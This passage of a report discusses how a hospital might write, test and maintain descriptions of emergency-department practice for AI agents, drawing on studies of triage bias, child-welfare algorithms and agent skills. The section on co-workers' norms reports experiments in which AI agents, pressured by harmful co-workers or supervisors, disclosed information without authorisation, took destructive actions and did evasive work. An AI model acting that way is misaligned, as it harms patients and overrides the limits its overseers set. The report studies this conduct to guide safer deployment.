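Discriminatory routines are harder to find because people may follow them without intending to or even noticing. In *Sociodemographic Disparities in Queue Jumping for Emergency Department Care*, Sangal, Su and colleagues (2023) analysed 314,763 visits to two American emergency departments. Staff were supposed to see patients in order of urgency and then arrival time, but only 53.2% of patients received care in that order. Staff passed over 28.8% at least once in favour of a less urgent patient, or an equally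 urgent one who had arrived later. After adjusting for urgency, crowding, staffing and other factors, the researchers found that this happened about 5% more often to Black and Hispanic patients than to white patients, 6% more often to Spanish speakers than to English speakers, and 11% more often to patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, than to privately insured patients.

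Some of these decisions may have had medical reasons that the records omit, and the researchers found no such differences among the most severe emergencies. No interview or week of observation could have revealed the pattern, because reliably telling a rate of 30% from one of 28.5% takes roughly 14,000 visits in each group. An agent that learned to order the queue from past decisions would learn the disparity too, and staff reviewing its description would see nothing wrong. The hospital therefore has to compare groups of patients in its records before it lets an agent copy how staff choose patients.

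Enforcing the official order might not be fair either, because the urgency scores that determine it may already be biased. *Racial Differences in Triage for Emergency Department Patients with Subjective Chief Complaints* (Peitzman, Carreras Tartak et al., 2023) reports that staff often give Black and Hispanic patients lower urgency scores than white patients.

In other cases, departing from a recommendation protects people. An American county uses an algorithm to help child welfare workers decide which reports about families to investigate. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compares the workers' decisions with those the algorithm would have made alone, in cases where workers had a choice. The algorithm would have sent 67.9% of Black children's cases and 50.0% of white children's to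 investigation, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. The workers investigated 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points. An agent that treated every disagreement between the workers and the algorithm as the workers' error would have more than doubled the gap.

The researchers recalculated their published figures after the county sent corrected data. The gap hardly changed, but their finding that the algorithm was more accurate than the workers reversed, and they no longer claim that either is more accurate. Human discretion is also not always fairer. In *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, giving workers an algorithm's risk score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children.

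For the 15 reversed visits, the manager therefore needs to know whether doctors start early when there is a queue, and also whether doing so helps or harms patients. Starting early could protect patients from delays caused by a slow rule. It could also mean missing a warning sign that a triage nurse would have caught, or favouring patients who speak the doctor's language. The compiler should check what happened to the 15 patients, and to the people they overtook, before anyone tells the agent to do the same.

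### How co-workers' norms change an agent's safety

Even an agent with a carefully reviewed description may pick up worse habits from those it works with. *Workerville* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving agents the same 210 office tasks under 16 sets of working conditions. The conditions differed in the supervisor's attitude, the norms of the agent's co-workers (also AI agents), and the agent's memories of past work. Protective co-workers recommended checks and objected to unsafe requests, while harmful ones presented shortcuts as efficient or helpful.

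Across six models, agents disclosed information without authorisation in 2.4% of runs with protective co-workers, 16.5% with neutral ones and 23.4% with harmful ones. Replacing protective co-workers with harmful ones also raised the rate of destructive actions by 47.5 percentage points and the rate of poor or evasive work by 34.1 points. The direction of the effect was the same for every model.

When the supervisor pressed for unsafe action, adding protective co-workers reduced the overall rate of unsafe behaviour by only 5.8 points, leaving it above 50%. When an agent had hostile or careless memories, adding a supportive supervisor and protective co-workers made its behaviour worse by 14.5 points, which is hard to explain.

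The harmful co-workers openly encouraged unsafe actions, so the experiment measured the effects of pressure as well as example. The models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are no longer the strongest. But *Got a Secret?* (2026) also found that agents became more likely to treat sensitive information as shareable after seeing others disclose it. A hospital should therefore not let an agent revise its own norms based on what its colleagues do. If nurses discuss patients by name in a group chat, the agent can record this as a practice, but a person should decide whether the agent may join in.

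### Why staff keep quiet about failures

Sorting good workarounds from bad ones depends on hearing about when they went wrong. Staff may not mention these failures if managers could trace a record to them and use it against them. Li and Zhao acknowledge this problem with their own method, which depends on honest accounts of failure. Staff can also hide a failure by relabelling it. The review *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings* includes a study in which nurses avoided reporting errors by redefining what counted as an error.

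A practice description can look finished because new exceptions have stopped appearing, when people have only stopped reporting them. Li and Zhao call this danger silence-induced false stability. Suppose an exception occurs in 5% of cases. If staff always report it, the chance that 30 cases in a row will fail to reveal it is 0.95³⁰, or 21%. If they report it only one time in ten, the chance is 0.995³⁰, or 86%.

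Li and Zhao ask whether organisations should keep the original stories apart from the rules drawn from them, and who should be able to read each. An agent needs to know that a specialist's next patient must be able to wait safely, but not which doctor learned this or when. The interviewer could keep the story in a restricted file, combine several incidents before writing the rule, and delete the story once the doctor has confirmed that the rule is right. Combining incidents matters most in a small department, where leaving out names is not enough to hide who was involved. Somebody outside the line of management could do the interviews, and the written promise not to use observers' notes for discipline should cover these stories too.

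The interviewer cannot promise total confidentiality, because a hospital may have to act on serious harm to a patient. The interviewer should explain that limit before the doctor starts talking. If the question is only how often something happens, a study may be able to avoid personal records. Rahe and colleagues measured hand hygiene by room and hour, without storing any data that identified staff.

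Li and Zhao present no field data, so how much these protections would increase candour is unknown. A hospital can at least check for underreporting by comparing staff reports with the log. If the log shows that doctors still see 15 in every 100 patients before triage, but nobody has mentioned such a case for months, the compiler should ask why staff have stopped reporting them.

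## Testing a description and keeping it up to date

When staff stop correcting a description, it may be accurate, or they may have stopped reading it. A hospital can check its accuracy with four tests, listed here from cheapest to most expensive: staff correct the text, someone uses it to predict what happens on occasions its compiler never saw, an agent attempts the same tasks with and without it, and the agent works on the ward under supervision. Dignum's checks that a practice is feasible, normative and complete can come first, since they need no new data.

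### Correction by the people described

One person from each role reads the description alone and marks anything wrong or missing. Alcaras and Ricci (2025) did something similar in *Configuration Work*, a study of eight students who used LLMs in internships and other professional work. They gave the students drafts of their account to annotate, then discussed the drafts with the group.

A correction such as "We don't wait for the scan if he's getting worse" suggests that the description misstates when a norm applies. If a doctor and a specialist correct the same line in opposite directions, the compiler probably relied on people in only one role for a purpose, a value or a counts-as rule. A page without corrections is harder to interpret, because a busy nurse may have approved it after a quick glance.

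Whoever compiles the description can check how closely reviewers read it by adding a few deliberate mistakes and warning them that it contains some. Software testers call this error seeding. Suppose reviewers find three of five planted mistakes and six real ones. If both kinds are equally easy to spot, reviewers find about 60% of mistakes, so the description started with about 6 / 0.6 = 10 real ones, and about four are still unfound. Real mistakes are often subtler than planted ones, so the number left is probably higher.

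### Predicting occasions the compiler has not seen

Before writing the description, the compiler sets aside some occasions, preferably from later weeks, with different staff on duty. Somebody who doesn't know the outcomes reads what staff knew at the start of each occasion and uses the description to predict what the staff did next.

A description can be wrong in two ways. A missed expectation is one the participants held but the description left out, which suggests a missing condition, action or branch of the plan pattern. A false expectation is one the description gave the reader but the participants did not hold. It suggests that a condition is too broad, or that the compiler recorded a habit as a norm.

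In this invented test, senior doctors needed a specialist in 200 consultations. In 190, the specialist's next patient could safely wait, and the doctor phoned the specialist. In the other 10, the next patient could not wait, so the doctor looked for someone else. Version A of the description does not mention the next patient, while Version B does but is too cautious about who can wait.

| | Version A | Version B |
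|---|---|---|
| Calls predicted correctly | 190 of 190 | 171 of 190 |
| Exceptions predicted correctly | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Missed exceptions | 10 | 1 |
| False exceptions | 0 | 19 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 90% |

Version A is more accurate, but an agent using it would call the specialist away every time the next patient was in danger. Version B's mistakes mostly cause a short delay while somebody looks for another specialist. If a false exception does one unit of harm and a missed one does *w* units, A's mistakes do 10*w* units of harm and B's do *w* + 19. B therefore does less harm whenever *w* is greater than 19/9, or about 2.1. A seizure in the waiting room is far more than twice as bad as a short delay, so B is the better version.

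Ten exceptions are too few to measure B's success rate precisely. Nine successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 56% to nearly 100%. The compiler can add exceptions from incident reports, but should then report results for exceptions and ordinary cases separately, because the combined sample no longer reflects how often each occurs.

A wrong prediction may also mean that the doctor broke a norm, so the compiler should ask before changing the description. This test reveals little about purposes and counts-as rules.

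### The same tasks with and without the description

The third test needs a working agent and a safe copy of the hospital's systems. The agent attempts each task twice, once with the description and once without it. Ulan uulu and colleagues used this design at Siemens, with twelve evaluators and five scenarios. Their full agent also had a component that the baseline lacked, for sorting requests, so the experts' knowledge may not account for the whole gain.

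Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison in *SkillsBench*. They tested agent skills, which are folders of written instructions and sometimes scripts, on 87 tasks in fields such as finance, science and office work. Eighteen combinations of a model and an agent program attempted each task three times under each condition. Skills written by people raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. Older papers give other figures because the set of tasks has changed, and *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) warns against comparing results from different versions.

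In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested the instruction files that programmers keep beside a project's code for AI agents to read. They used 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written such a file, and 300 tasks from projects without one. The table gives success rates from both studies, with the AGENTS.md rows averaged across four agents.

| Comparison | No instructions | Written by people | Written by models |
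|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench, all 18 combinations | 33.9% | 50.5% | Not tested |
| SkillsBench, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 61.2% | 34.9% |
| SkillsBench, GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | 66.5% | 35.5% |
| SkillsBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 60.8% | 24.5% |
| AGENTS.md, 138 tasks | 59.6% | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| AGENTS.md, 300 tasks | 48.8% | Not available | 48.3% |

In the AGENTS.md study, neither developer-written nor model-written files changed the success rate by more than chance could explain, and the model-written files raised costs by over 20%. The success rate was about 4 percentage points higher with developers' files than with models' files (the paper's figure of 7% is relative).

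The two studies probably disagree because their instructions contained different kinds of information. Many SkillsBench tasks need specialised procedures that models know poorly. Li and colleagues also rejected proposed tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, which will have raised the average gain. The AGENTS.md files often repeated what an agent could read elsewhere in the project. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted the other documentation, even files written by models improved results, by 2.7% on average. A hospital's description should therefore help if it records which specialists accept calls, but not if it explains what a consultation is.

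The same reasoning may explain why models wrote worse instructions than people. In SkillsBench, each agent had to write its own skills before attempting the task, with no new source of knowledge to draw on. Some agents never opened what they had written, some used up effort on the writing, and some confidently wrote things that were wrong. GPT-4o, by contrast, extracted useful guidance when it had records of expert teachers' replies to work from. These results are a reason not to let a model invent a description, but they do not count against having a model draft one from interviews and staff correct it.

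A third comparison, Khatri's *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), tested two agents on up to 17 programming tasks and found no clear effect on success. Near misses came from poor programming, not missing information. But the test was small. Khatri estimates that reliably detecting a 10-point difference would take 120 to 200 tasks. A hospital therefore needs well over a hundred different consultations, and repeating the same dozen many times is a poor substitute.

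In one of Khatri's smaller findings, a project's file warned that its full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With the file in its instructions, Claude Code ran the full set an average of 2.44 times per attempt instead of 3.67, and the work took about a quarter less time. The finding comes from five tasks and emerged only in later analysis, but it shows why the hospital should count delays and interruptions as well as correct results.

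If a description makes no difference to an agent's performance, one can check the agent's activity record to see whether the agent opened it. If the agent did open it, the description may contain only general knowledge, or the tasks may not depend on local practice. A description can also make the agent perform worse, as skills did on 13 of the 87 SkillsBench tasks. In the failures that Li and colleagues examined, the skill typically gave one correct but demanding procedure without stating its limits or offering a simpler alternative. In a practice description, the fields to check for similar faults would be the conditions of the norms and strategies, and the list of possible actions.

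### How long the description should be

In SkillsBench, compact skills raised success by 19.0 points and standard-length ones by 21.5, while detailed ones raised it by 14.5 and comprehensive ones by only 0.7. Tasks with two or three skills gained 19.0 points, and tasks with four or more gained 10.1. Each task had its own skills, so the longest ones may have helped less because they were paired with the hardest tasks. Gloaguen and colleagues found no relationship between length and success, but the developer-written files they studied were all fairly short, at 24 to 2,003 words.

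A description's length probably matters less than whether each line gives the agent information it could not work out itself. Exceptions should appear next to the rules they limit, and cutting one to save space would be a mistake, because an agent is least likely to guess the rare cases.

### A trial under supervision

In the last test, the agent proposes each step and a member of staff approves, changes or rejects it. This takes staff time and involves real patients, so the agent should pass the cheaper tests first. Staff give a short reason whenever they overrule it, and the reason often identifies the field at fault:

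| What staff say | Field to check |
|---|---|
| "She's not here, whatever the schedule says" | Resources |
| "You can't ask a junior doctor to do that" | Norms |
| "He'd already agreed to take the patient" | Counts-as rules |
| "It worked, but the whole clinic ran late" | Values |
| "We skip that at night" | Plan pattern |

A trial can also fail without any complaints. Staff who approve every proposal within two seconds have probably stopped checking, so a second person should review a sample of the approved steps. After 100 consultations without a serious error, the true rate of such errors could still be about 3%, according to Li and Zhao's formula for unseen exceptions.

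The hospital can then let the agent take harmless steps alone, such as looking up a schedule, and require approval for the rest. *Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) proposes relaxing supervision of each skill separately as its record of safe use grows. An agent might be allowed to book appointments alone long before it is allowed to move them.

### Owners, versions and reviews

If every agent has its own copy of a description, correcting one copy leaves the others wrong. Kirchdorfer and colleagues propose an organisational memory, a shared store of rules for all of a company's agents. In their example, a company lowers the price difference it will accept on an invoice from €250 to €100, and a single edit changes what every agent does. Each rule has an owner, such as the finance department for payment rules, and permission to read a rule does not include permission to change it. Their experiment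 with purchase requests tested only whether agents used the rules correctly, so it does not show whether people could keep the rules up to date.

For the emergency department, the stored record of one strategy might look like this (the details are invented):

| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Rule | A senior doctor telephones a specialist if the specialist's next patient can safely wait |
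| Owner | Lead consultant, emergency department |
| Who may propose a change | Any member of staff, or the agent |
| Who must approve it | The owner and a specialist |
| Depends on | A specialist on duty; a telephone that the specialist answers |
| Evidence | Interviews and observed shifts, in a restricted file |
| History | Version 3, 4 May: added the condition about the next patient |
| Next review | 4 November, or when the rota changes |

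Before approving a change, the owner should see the old and new wording side by side and rerun the predictions on the held-back occasions. A case that has prompted an edit is no longer an unseen test, so the compiler needs to keep adding new cases. People investigating an incident should be able to see old versions, but the agent should not, because agents in the Era benchmark were very poor at recognising which of several similar records was current.

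Keeping a rule's history also protects it from bad edits. *SKILL-KD* (2026), an experiment with skills that agents revise themselves, identifies three ways repeated edits can do damage. A rule can come to fit the latest case too closely, the file can fill up with incidental details, or an edit can overwrite good guidance. In one example, an agent kept changing a rule about copying numbers from documents. When it could look up the earlier cases, it split the rule into two stable ones, one for leaving out units already given in the question and one for keeping currency symbols printed in the document.

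Bakal reports an actual deployment at Yahoo of 87 skills, which cover topics such as security, software releases and new employees' first days. Each skill cites an official source, and every change must pass a review against 24 criteria. When a skill gives a wrong or incomplete answer, an engineer can file a report stating whether, for example, the skill is missing, lacks a precondition or came up for the wrong question. In the first 57 days, users filed 26 such reports, and the maintainers dealt with all of them.

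In a survey, 40 active users estimated that the skills saved them an average of 2.6 hours a week. This is weak evidence of a benefit because there was no comparison group, half of these users had received a better AI model around the same time, and Bakal led the project. The account of what went wrong is more useful. Engineers on other teams struggled to get permission to contribute, so one team wrote most of the skills. Agents sometimes chose another team's overlapping skill and gave the wrong advice. Installed copies did not check for updates, so some engineers could have been unknowingly following month-old instructions.

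### Telling a change from a run of exceptions

An agent may follow an outdated description without causing a visible error. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) makes this point about skills for software projects. If the emergency department moved its requests to a messaging app but left the old form working, an agent could keep filing forms that specialists read a day late.

The easiest way to notice that a rule is out of date is to watch the things it depends on. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) describes a program that does this for software skills and ignores changes that don't affect them. In a study of 49 real skills, at least 86% of its alarms were correct, though this figure doesn't show how many outdated skills it missed. A hospital could check its rota and equipment list in the same way, but no database records that a specialist has become less willing to take calls.

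Other changes appear only as more frequent exceptions. In the invented log, doctors saw 15% of patients before triage. Suppose somebody now checks 20 visits a week and finds that doctors saw six of the patients, or 30%, before triage. If nothing has changed, the chance of six or more such cases in a week is about 7%, so it would happen three or four times a year. Two such weeks in a row would occur by chance in about one year in five, and three in a row in only about one year in 70. A sensible rule would be to ask staff after two such weeks in a row and to treat three in a row as a probable change.

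These figures assume that visits are independent, but a flu outbreak or an absent nurse could easily cause three unusual weeks. The compiler should check whether the exceptions continue once the outbreak ends or the nurse returns, and whether they involve many doctors or just one. People's reactions are even better evidence. Staff still apologise for skipping triage or explain why they had to when they see it as an exception, but after a real change they teach the new order to newcomers and correct anyone who follows the old one.

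Until staff confirm or reject the change, the agent should follow the current version where that is safe and ask where it is not. If staff confirm the change, the owner dates the new version and the compiler collects new occasions for testing, because predictions about the old practice do not test the new version.

### How the agent changes the practice

Some changes will come from the agent itself. Alcaras and Ricci followed eight students for seven months and found that they adjusted their work to fit the LLM. A law student learned to divide what had felt like a single task into small steps. A researcher found that she was spending too long on literature reviews, which the LLM had made easier, and too little on thinking. Some students found routine tasks duller than before. The study had no comparison group, and the students used general chatbots rather than agents with practice descriptions,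 so it shows what kinds of change to look for but not how common they are.

In the emergency department, an agent's description could be accurate when it starts work, but by making specialists easy to find, the agent could lead to more calls. Specialists might then stop answering, and the workaround would fail because it depended on being used only occasionally.

The agent also changes the records. Suppose doctors make half of their requests by form and half by telephone. The agent then starts making 60% of all requests for them, always by form. The share of requests made by form rises to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80%, although the doctors' habits have not changed. A program that updated the description from these records would attribute the agent's habit to the department and might list the form as a norm. Every entry therefore needs to show whether a person or an agent acted, and updates should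 not count the agent's actions as evidence of what people expect.

To measure the agent's effect, the hospital needs observations from before the agent arrives. It can then introduce the agent in one part of the department at a time and compare that part with the others. The comparison should cover every purpose of the practice, including those the agent does not serve directly. For example, a consultation is also meant to teach junior doctors, and if the agent always chooses the specialist, they may never learn whom to call or why.
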